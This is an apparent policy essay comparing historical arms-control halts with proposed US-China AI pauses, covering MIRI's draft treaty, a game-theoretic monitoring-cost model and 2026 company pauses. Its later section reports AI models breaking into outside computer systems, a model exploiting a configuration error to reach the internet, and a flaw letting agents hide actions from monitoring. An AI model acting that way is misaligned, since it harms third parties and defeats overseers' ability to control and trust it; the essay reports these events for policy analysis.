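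In September 2026 the American air force secretary confirmed for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit, but did not describe them. The Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) says that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but does not clearly prohibit conventional ones. In late October China tested an orbital weapon about 200 miles up, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. Sources told Reuters that the weapon was designed to strike satellites physically but that the test left no dangerous debris. Nobody has said publicly whether the weapon hit anything, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says China Tested Space Weapon in Low-Earth Orbit*.

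China's foreign ministry responded by repeating its call for a binding treaty. Russia has told the United Nations that it will stop providing information on its military satellites (*Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*), although a 1970s convention requires it to register them.

Russia, China and India are not publicly known to have destroyed a satellite with a ground-launched missile since the American pledge. That is weak evidence that the pledge influenced them, since China had already gone 15 years without doing so and India had done so only once, in 2019. China avoided creating debris in its test, which suggests that Beijing sees drawbacks to debris, but the risk to its own satellites and space station is enough to explain that.

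Washington's clearest gain was diplomatic. It had opposed the Russian and Chinese draft treaty for years without offering an alternative, and the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* says this often left it on the defensive in UN votes. After the pledge, Russia and China had to explain why they had voted no.

### Rivals and bystanders

| | Germ weapons, 1969 | Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Anti-satellite tests, 2022 |
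|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States gave up | A working programme and its stockpile | About 2,150 ground-launched warheads and deployments at sea | A kind of test it had not run for 14 years |
| What it kept | Nuclear and chemical weapons, defensive research | Long-range weapons and bombs in Europe | The missiles themselves and all other space weapons |
| Could rivals check? | Hardly | Only in part | Yes |
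| Did the main rival already want to stop? | Apparently not | Yes | Only as part of a different bargain |
| Who followed? | Many states by treaty, but the Soviet Union cheated | The Soviet Union, then Russia, with some doubts about compliance | 36 states that had never run such a test |

How rivals responded doesn't seem to depend on how much the United States gave up or how easily others could check. It gave up the most in 1969, when it abandoned a whole class of weapons, and its main rival expanded its own germ weapons program. The State Department called the 2022 pledge on anti-satellite tests "verifiable and attributable by many parties" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, 2022), yet the rivals refused to match it. Others could check very little of the 1991 cuts to short-range nuclear arms, and Moscow followed at once.

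In 1991, by contrast, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, already wanted to be rid of the weapons. The nuclear test halts showed the same pattern. Three cases can't prove that it holds, and Gorbachev also had a motive few governments share, because his country was collapsing.

The response to the 2022 American pledge on anti-satellite tests also shows that the number of countries that follow a halt can be misleading. If dozens of countries without leading AI companies endorsed an American halt on AI, their support might make it harder for new competitors to appear and would isolate a government that refused, but it would be almost no evidence about whether China would stop.

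### How the 1969 decision could succeed without restraining Moscow

Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but it holds up well as a judgment about what weapons the United States needed.

The United States gave up a weapon that its president never expected to use. It kept the nuclear forces meant to deter a germ attack, and the Soviet Union never launched one. Americans no longer risked an anthrax leak from a weapons factory like the one in Sverdlovsk. The United States also gained a treaty that banned germ weapons for nearly every country and later gave it and Britain grounds to demand access to Soviet sites.

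Matching the Soviet germ weapons programme would not have protected Americans from it, and would have given Moscow a real reason for running it. For decades, the United States acted on the argument that a state need not copy a rival's dangerous project.

Giving up germ weapons also had drawbacks. For almost twenty years the United States had little idea how far the Soviet programme had advanced, and American defences suffered. When the country went to war with Iraq in 1991, it did not have enough anthrax vaccine for all its troops. The favourable verdict also relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which was never tested. That threat may deter an open germ attack, but a government that could pass off an outbreak as natural might not have feared it. The decision looks worse if such a disguised attack was likely.

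It is harder to tell whether the American decision helped keep germ weapons from poorer states, as hoped. By the late 1980s American officials suspected about ten countries of working on them, more than when the convention was signed. Iraq built up its programme long after the United States had closed its own. There might have been more programmes, with better weapons, if the United States had kept publishing and improving the methods, but this can't be shown from the number of suspected countries.

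That part of the 1969 reasoning most resembles the argument about AI. People who want the United States to stop alone often say that Chinese companies would lose the research they now copy. The Soviet Union no longer had an American weapons programme to copy after 1969, yet it went further than the Americans had. It could do so partly because Nixon's decision did not stop American universities from advancing genetic engineering and publishing the results, which Biopreparat needed.

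## Negotiated agreement as the first step

After giving up its biological weapons in 1969, the United States had little left to offer the Soviet Union in return for a right to inspect Soviet laboratories. People who want to negotiate before stopping AI development hope to avoid that position. If two states halt on the same day, neither is exposed to a rival that carries on. Each can offer to stop in exchange for the other stopping, and each can insist on inspections before it gives anything up.

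The case for negotiating an agreement first is strongest in a prisoner's dilemma, where a rival would exploit a state that stopped alone but may keep an agreement if cheating would probably restart the race. In an assurance game, inspections can give each state the confidence it lacks that the others will stop too.

But these advantages begin only when the agreement takes effect. Until then, both states keep developing AI, and the talks may fail. Negotiations over atomic bombs, missiles and ozone-destroying gases differed in this respect.

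### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock, but only after the authority was working. Baruch also wanted to prevent the great powers from vetoing United Nations punishment of violators.

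Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and then agree on controls. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union stopped work on atomic weapons during the talks. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and Soviet scientists started their first reactor on 25 December, five days before the vote. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in mid-1946 to about fifty in mid-1948, the year before the first Soviet test.

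This failure doesn't show that an American halt would have worked better. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies had already obtained the design of an American one, so his scientists didn't need to copy any further American progress.

Negotiating may not settle who goes first. In the 1946 talks on atomic weapons, Baruch and Gromyko both accepted a world without atomic bombs as the goal, at least in public, but disagreed about the order of the steps. Negotiators on AI could also get stuck if China wanted American companies to stop training before it admitted inspectors, and the United States wanted inspectors in China before it stopped anything.

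### Deploying missiles while negotiating

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach any city in Western Europe. NATO, the American-led alliance, decided in December 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and to offer negotiations in the meantime. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviets scrapped all their missiles of this kind.

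The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced his own halt in March 1982, saying that his country would deploy no more such missiles in its European territory. The Soviet Union already had about 300 SS-20s, while none of NATO's new missiles had arrived, so NATO governments dismissed the halt as an attempt to freeze a Soviet advantage.

The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in 1985. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet, and had inspected each other's bases.

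Supporters of the deployment credit it with this result, because Moscow accepted in 1987 roughly what it had rejected in 1981, once NATO had missiles to give up in return. But the deployment first led the Soviets to walk out of the talks, and the two leaders who followed Brezhnev faced the same pressure without agreeing. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the cost and danger of the arms race, and in early 1987 he stopped insisting that Reagan limit his missile-defence programme as part of the same deal. The pressure probably improved the terms, but getting them required a change of leadership in Moscow.

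The case suggests that a state should keep building until its rival signs. That advice is riskier for AI. The American missiles were dangerous mainly if launched, and soldiers could destroy them once a treaty was signed. No treaty can make engineers forget what they learned by building superintelligence. People who fear a loss of control also think that building it is itself the danger, so racing for leverage would make sense to them only if the talks were sure to finish before either side built dangerous systems.

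### Spray cans and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that one-sided bans and a treaty can be part of the same process. Manufacturers used gases called CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, all without waiting for a treaty.

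The other large producers did much less. In 1980 the European Community agreed to cut its use of CFCs in sprays to 30 percent below the 1976 level and to cap its production capacity, which was already well above its output. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level. When treaty talks began, each side wanted the world to adopt the measures it had already taken. The United States and its partners proposed a ban on CFC sprays, and the Europeans proposed a cap on capacity.

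Still, the bans made a treaty easier to reach. Under them, companies had shown that they could replace CFCs in sprays cheaply. American producers feared that the US government would impose more rules on them alone, and in 1986 they supported international limits that would also bind their foreign competitors. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 added urgency. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve CFC production and use by the end of the 1990s and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

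Acting alone on CFCs was also much safer than acting alone on AI would be. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would benefit the United States far more than they cost, even if no other country made them. A country that kept using CFCs gained cheaper products, such as hairspray, but no military advantage. This precedent is better support for narrow, inexpensive restraints on AI before a treaty than for a complete halt.

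### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and nearly all other states would join. The halt to dangerous AI development would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agreed that their methods worked, which could take decades.

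The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a run uses:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the upper limit is well below what Chinese and American companies had already used. People could keep using existing models.

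To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 such chips running at half their peak speed would take two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

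The draft also bans some research, which its drafters admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed for a given level of capability by about two thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the upper limit would match one that uses 27 times as many operations today. The transformer alone cut the number needed by a factor of about seven. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this kind of research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections.

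If a country refused to join, the coalition would deny it chips and chip-making equipment, then impose sanctions, and finally act to disrupt its project. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because an American halt alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a halt agreed between the United States and China, but enforced nowhere else, might gain a couple of years. A halt by two countries could therefore fail for the same reason as a halt by one, though later.

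They acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would create tools that governments could abuse. It would also leave the chips intact, so a country that openly abandoned the treaty could start training quickly. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use. As of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to any of this, so the draft includes a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

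### Plan A and the timing of a pause

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would let development go much further before stopping it. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited facilities, and research is open to scrutiny.

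Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research. If such systems already exist, inspectors must control how people use them as well as what people train, because the systems could invent more efficient algorithms. A later pause lets people benefit from more capable AI, which the AI Futures Project expects to be the most useful for safety research. Scher and colleagues consider it a gamble to rely on such AI to solve alignment, since it might itself be unaligned.

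Plan A's dates also show how much an agreement-first policy depends on timing. If the earliest estimates from the AI Futures Project's own members are right, AI will fully automate software engineering in about 2027, two years before the scenario's agreement begins.

### Using pressure to get China to sign

Both proposals need China's consent. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. China would then compare a deal with a future in which the United States made China's position worse, which resembles NATO's approach in the 1980s.

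The obvious threat, restricting China's access to advanced chips, is losing force. According to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to capture nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34 to 21 percent. To develop its own industry, Beijing has also avoided Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump was willing to sell. But Chinese companies still smuggle American chips and rent them in other countries, so they clearly want more than they can get.

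China can retaliate too. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China controls rare earths used in missiles and drones and makes many components for American data centres. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* recounts that Chinese retaliation led Trump to back down during the 2025 trade war. Beijing may therefore doubt that he would carry out a new threat.

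For pressure to work, China must also believe that the United States would remove it after a deal. The Biden administration introduced the main chip controls in 2022 without offering to lift them in return for a joint pause. If China thinks the controls are meant to keep it behind no matter what it does, it has a reason to build its own chips and little reason to negotiate.

China might even be the country making the threat. In a scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company automates nearly all remote work while the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless the United States slows its AI development. The two governments then agree on monitoring that falls mostly on the United States, and China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains. The United States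 would accept nearly all of the restraint in exchange for peace.

### What it costs to deter cheating

Monitoring is expensive, so governments will fund only a limited amount of it. According to Gan, two countries can sustain a joint pause only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than that country gains from cooperating.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for each country:

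| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances and the rival fails to respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If a country cheats and inspectors find out in time, its rival restarts development and the cheating country's payoff is 1.0, the same as in a race. If inspectors don't find out in time, its payoff is 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, because its average payoff then falls to 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement.

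In Gan's catch-up model, a follower that secretly continues development at the start of the pause overtakes the paused leader in 12 months, so inspectors have to catch it before then. Inspectors who would take 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme have a 32 percent chance of finding it within 12. Gan assumes that this level of monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86. That is less than the 1.5 each gains from pausing together rather than racing, so both would accept the monitoring.

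Inspectors' work gets harder the longer the pause lasts, because both countries keep installing chips. If the country that is behind starts cheating later, it has more computing power and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI hasn't changed. Inspectors therefore have less time to detect the cheating.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower would need to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
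|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months of the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. More monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

The date is very sensitive to the inputs:

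- If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can sustain the pause until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, they can't sustain it even at the start.
- If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a violation, the pause is sustainable only until month 10.9. The date is the same if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six.
- If the agreement commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, the date moves to month 25.5. Cooperation is then safer and therefore worth more.

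Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. His example also assumes that a country gains something decisive by overtaking a paused rival, although in his catch-up model the rival could still finish first. He counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm a country may suffer when inspectors see its secrets.

The date in this result is less reliable than the direction, which is that a pause on training becomes harder to protect if both countries keep adding chips. A limit on new data centres, such as the one in the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, would slow this trend if China accepted it too. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or slower growth in computing power.

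### Agreements between near equals

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that Chinese progress should make the United States more willing to cooperate, because neither country could then count on winning the race. But Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, and comments that a country closing a gap so fast doesn't typically agree to slow down.

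Near equality makes the agreement harder to keep, even if it makes both countries more willing to sign. In Gan's model, a follower that relies less on copying catches up sooner, so inspectors have less time. The countries can sustain a pause for eight months if the follower would initially need 9.1 months to catch up, but for only two and a half months if it would need 7.6.

Rough estimates of Chinese computing power suggest a catch-up time of about seven to nine months, so an agreement might not last long at Gan's assumed monitoring cost. It could last much longer at half that cost, because the pause is then sustainable as long as the follower needs at least 3.45 months to catch up. A follower that needed 7.6 months at the start would still need 4.6 a year later, which is above that threshold.

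### Would China keep an agreement?

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a former State Department arms-control official argues that China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. If he is right, an agreement would have to work without relying on trust.

Advocates reply that inspections exist for that reason, and that Gan's condition assumes each country will cheat whenever it benefits from doing so. The objection is also stronger against stopping alone, because China could openly continue after a unilateral American halt without breaking any promise. Someone who distrusts Beijing can prefer a lone halt to a treaty only if the halt would be worthwhile even without a Chinese response.

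The monitoring in Gan's example deters cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. By his formula, reducing that rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains. A government that considered one successful breach fatal would need cheaper monitoring, a slower follower or much more to gain.

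### Would talks take too long?

The INF Treaty came eight years after NATO's double decision, and the Montreal Protocol came nine years after the American spray-can ban. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion article in Townhall, describes a conversation in which its author told a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. If Chinese officials generally associate arms control with the Soviet collapse, persuading them could take even longer. By mid-November 2026, American and Chinese officials had agreed in principle to coordinate on AI, but with few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

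Talks can also go quickly once leaders want a result. The Limited Test Ban Treaty came eight weeks after Kennedy's speech, though years of earlier work had prepared it. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement before there was demand for one so that governments could adopt it quickly in a crisis. The Center for American Progress proposes that the two countries set up an emergency line and define in advance what would count as a "genuine security threat" from AI that calls for slower development. They could do this without first agreeing to stop.

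Preparation reduces the delay after governments decide to act, but it can't make them decide. Delay is also harmful because governments may build secret facilities and more chips will be in circulation before inspections begin. People who expect dangerous AI within two or three years therefore have a reason to want some restraint before a treaty is ready.

### Does stopping first give away bargaining power?

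The leader's most valuable offer in a negotiation is its own restraint. Critics argue that if the leader has already stopped, the follower has received that restraint without giving anything in return. The United States may have made this mistake with germ weapons.

Under Gan's payoffs, the follower gains 1.5 by agreeing to a joint pause while the leader is still racing, because its payoff rises from 1.0 to 2.5. If the leader has stopped for good, the follower expects 3.2 from racing alone, so joining the pause would lower its payoff by 0.7. The leader would then have to compensate it with something else, such as chips or economic benefits.

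This argument assumes that the leader's halt is permanent and that the follower wants to keep developing AI alone. If the follower expects the leader to resume, it must again compare a joint pause with a race, although it can benefit from the delay in the meantime. If the follower fears the technology as much as the leader does, as in an assurance game, it prefers joint restraint even after the leader has stopped.

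A leader that halts its training runs still has its chips, its existing models and its control over exports to bargain with, and it can offer to share the results of safety research. It would lose more bargaining power if researchers left or the government stopped maintaining data centres, because its threat to resume would become less believable each month.

A government that refuses to stop first also gives up a chance to build trust. If Beijing thinks American officials talk about safety to protect their lead, continued racing gives it no reason to change its mind. Gorbachev gained little in his talks with Reagan by halting nuclear tests, but the halt persuaded many members of Congress. So a halt may weaken a government's position in one negotiation while increasing the number of people on the other side who want an agreement.

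### Pledges that wait for others

A government can also commit now to a halt that starts only when others join. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's estimated CFC consumption.

The INF talks are a closer example of a pledge by one state. West Germany owned 72 shorter-range missiles that carried American warheads, and the Soviets wanted them gone. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to dismantle them if the superpowers eliminated their own missiles as planned. His promise removed one of the last obstacles to the treaty, and West Germany gave up nothing until the superpowers had acted.

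Congress could similarly pass a law that bans training runs above a certain size once China accepts the same limit and admits inspectors. The law would last longer than a president's spoken offer. It would also test Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause, because Beijing would have to respond to a specific proposal.

The condition for an AI pledge to take effect needs careful drafting. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and a few of them have blocked it since 1996. An AI pledge that required every country with a data centre to join first would probably never take effect. One that required only China to join could take effect sooner, but it would need a plan for Chinese and American companies that moved their work abroad.

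A conditional pledge is also a weak signal of good intentions. An American government that expected China to refuse could make the promise for publicity and lose nothing. The United States could make the offer more convincing by making some concessions in advance, such as opening an American data centre to Chinese inspectors as a trial or accepting an independent body's judgement on whether China had met the terms.

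### Halts that expire

The other intermediate arrangement is a halt that lapses if the rival doesn't respond. Unlike a conditional pledge, it gives the rival something to observe, but it uses up part of the leader's advantage. In the simpler version of Gan's catch-up model, a three-month halt would close about two fifths of the capability gap if the United States had a six-month lead and the follower mostly copied.

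Such a halt has to end when promised, or its deadlines will be no more credible than Gorbachev's were. A law that expires automatically would be more credible, because the government would need a new vote to extend it.

A negotiated pause can also have an end date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies how the parties would know the treaty had served its purpose. He recommends an initial pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he chose that notice period to give the other parties time to react if a country outside the agreement began to build one.

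Finke also warns that companies would use a fixed pause to prepare for its end. They could collect data, plan training runs and lobby against renewal. A lone halt would create the same incentives, and a rival that expected American companies to resume on a known date might simply wait. The terms could limit some of these preparations, but planning would be much harder for inspectors to detect than training.

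The American government also has to ask for a response that China could give before the deadline. Three months is too short to negotiate a treaty, but it might be long enough for Beijing to suspend its largest training runs and let inspectors visit one data centre. The United States could then extend its halt for another three months. If Beijing did nothing, American companies would resume with a smaller lead.

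## How companies and governments responded to AI pauses and calls for them, 2023 to 2026

By late November 2026, neither the United States nor China had suspended development of the most capable AI models, so nobody had seen how one would respond if the other stopped. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each briefly halted some training in 2026 and called for a coordinated slowdown. Competitors and officials in both countries then had to decide how to interpret the halts and the calls.

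### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's promise

The open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause, has collected more than 30,000 signatures, according to Fudan University, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced a competing company, xAI, that July. But the letter called for restraint by others and did not commit its signatories to anything, so the reaction to it is little evidence of how a company would respond if a rival paused.

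Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei did not sign the letter, later promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition follows the logic of catch-up time, but it also releases Anthropic from its promise if a competitor gets close, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

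### Anthropic's call for a joint pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic was the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It did not offer to stop by itself. It applied the agreement-first position to companies, arguing that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one, and that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other.

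After Anthropic's call, the company and its competitors kept releasing AI products. Google released a new model in the same week, and Meta added an AI business assistant to its messaging services. Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models five days after the call. OpenAI had argued two days before the call that elected governments, not companies, should decide how fast AI develops.

The researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai who examined this episode found several reasons for suspicion:

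- Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion, had just filed for its share offering. Its reputation for safety helps it stand out from competitors, and the figures it used to show danger also showed investors how advanced its technology was.
- It was vague about whether it would slow its own work as much as it wanted others to slow theirs.
- A pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, which would prolong Anthropic's lead.
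- It works closely with American intelligence. The Financial Times had reported that six of its engineers were helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations.

Anthropic may still have been sincere. A company that believed its own warning might also want investors, and it can't easily choose when a danger appears. Some Americans shared the suspicion. The Fudan researchers cite David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to suppress cheaper open-source competitors, and an American industry analyst who asked whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was in a strong position.

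These doubts are hard to dispel when the company calling for restraint gives up nothing. If Anthropic had stopped its own training, the second complaint would have disappeared and the first would have been weaker. The last might have remained, because a company can stop training new models and still help American spies with its existing ones.

The researchers also doubted that a sincere pause would work, because companies can train models secretly in private data centres, no independent body exists to check them, and thousands of smaller developers would remain outside any arrangement. They thought that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities, and that a call led by companies could become "a rhetorical tool in state competition". The researchers are academics and their view is not official policy, but Chinese officials could easily reason the same way.

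### Pauses after security incidents

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies paused the training of new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped.

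No competitor is known to have stopped because OpenAI did. During OpenAI's pause, Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September (Reuters), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google). These releases don't show that either company considered joining the pause and refused, because both must have done most of the work on their models before it began. Eleven days is also too short for a competitor to learn of a pause, decide how to respond and act.

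OpenAI stopped to repair its own security, not to get others to follow, and restarted when it was satisfied with the repairs. A company that pauses to influence others would need to tell them what it has stopped, for how long, and what they should do in return. Without such terms, a competitor learns mainly that OpenAI has a problem, and might see a chance to catch up.

The pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its most advanced training and resume within days. A short halt is therefore less disruptive than it might seem, but outsiders can't assume it is still in force. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had been training again for three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

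Even invited inspectors had trouble checking OpenAI's systems. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed the company's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Chinese officials judging from abroad whether American companies had halted AI development would have much less evidence.

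The July incidents seem to have changed minds at OpenAI more than Anthropic's call had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier dismissed Anthropic's approach to policy as "fear-based marketing". After OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, he called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said that developers might have to control the pace of AI. OpenAI helped word the employees' letter asking the US government to support an international slowdown, and both companies endorsed it. The letter said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

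Altman therefore moved towards a competitor's position after seeing evidence of danger in his own laboratory, not after seeing the competitor make a sacrifice. One executive's change of mind can't show that governments would react the same way, but it fits the idea that a halt may persuade a rival mainly by revealing that the technology is dangerous, and less by showing goodwill.

### A small promise that a competitor matched

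On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. This is the clearest documented case of one AI company matching another's restraint.

Anthropic's promise resembles the first steps that Charles Osgood recommended for the Cold War superpowers. It was specific, Anthropic could make it without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI could copy it exactly. It was also easy to keep, because evaluators can watch a company train a model without slowing it down. Altman needed little persuading, since he had already discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials.

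Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Under his position, a company can hold back for its own reasons but has no duty to do so just because others have.

Opinion inside Meta may be less settled. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, published an essay about the danger of losing control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it "hard to imagine" that people would stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path", which falls short of asking Meta to stop.

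Amodei's essay also shows how an American proposal to slow down can alarm Beijing. Common Dreams reports that he told CBS the hardest problem for American companies was what to do if China didn't honour a slowdown. Part of his answer was to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that democracies would have time to be careful. This makes slowing down less risky for an American company, but to a Chinese official it means that the plan works only if China stays behind.

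### How Beijing responded

Two days after the essay appeared, China's foreign ministry said that "narratives of threat" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the Chinese government rejects calls for a slowdown because it sees them as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

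That phrase is her summary of the government's view. China's commerce ministry had used similar words a few days earlier, when it accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony", but it was responding to American accusations about Chinese companies. Beijing probably distrusts calls to slow down, but Washington has not offered a joint pause, so Beijing has not rejected one.

In June, President Xi warned of a possible "loss of control" of AI, and in July he said that countries must work together to keep it under human control. He may not mean the same thing by "loss of control" as American safety researchers do. Chinese sources use the phrase in many senses, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom the Center for American Progress cites.

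The Center also suggests that the Communist Party believes it has its own laboratories under control, and fears most that an American company under pressure from investors will release something uncontrollable. If so, an American halt would remove the danger Beijing fears most without giving it a reason to stop Chinese projects. Chinese leaders might also have concluded from the July break-ins that OpenAI was careless, rather than that advanced AI is hard to contain.

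Detailed evidence might correct that impression. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argues that Americans can influence China by honestly showing what they observe and what they are doing about it. The Center proposed that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on OpenAI's July incident and take questions. This would not require the United States to stop anything, and Chinese engineers could then judge whether their own agents might behave the same way.

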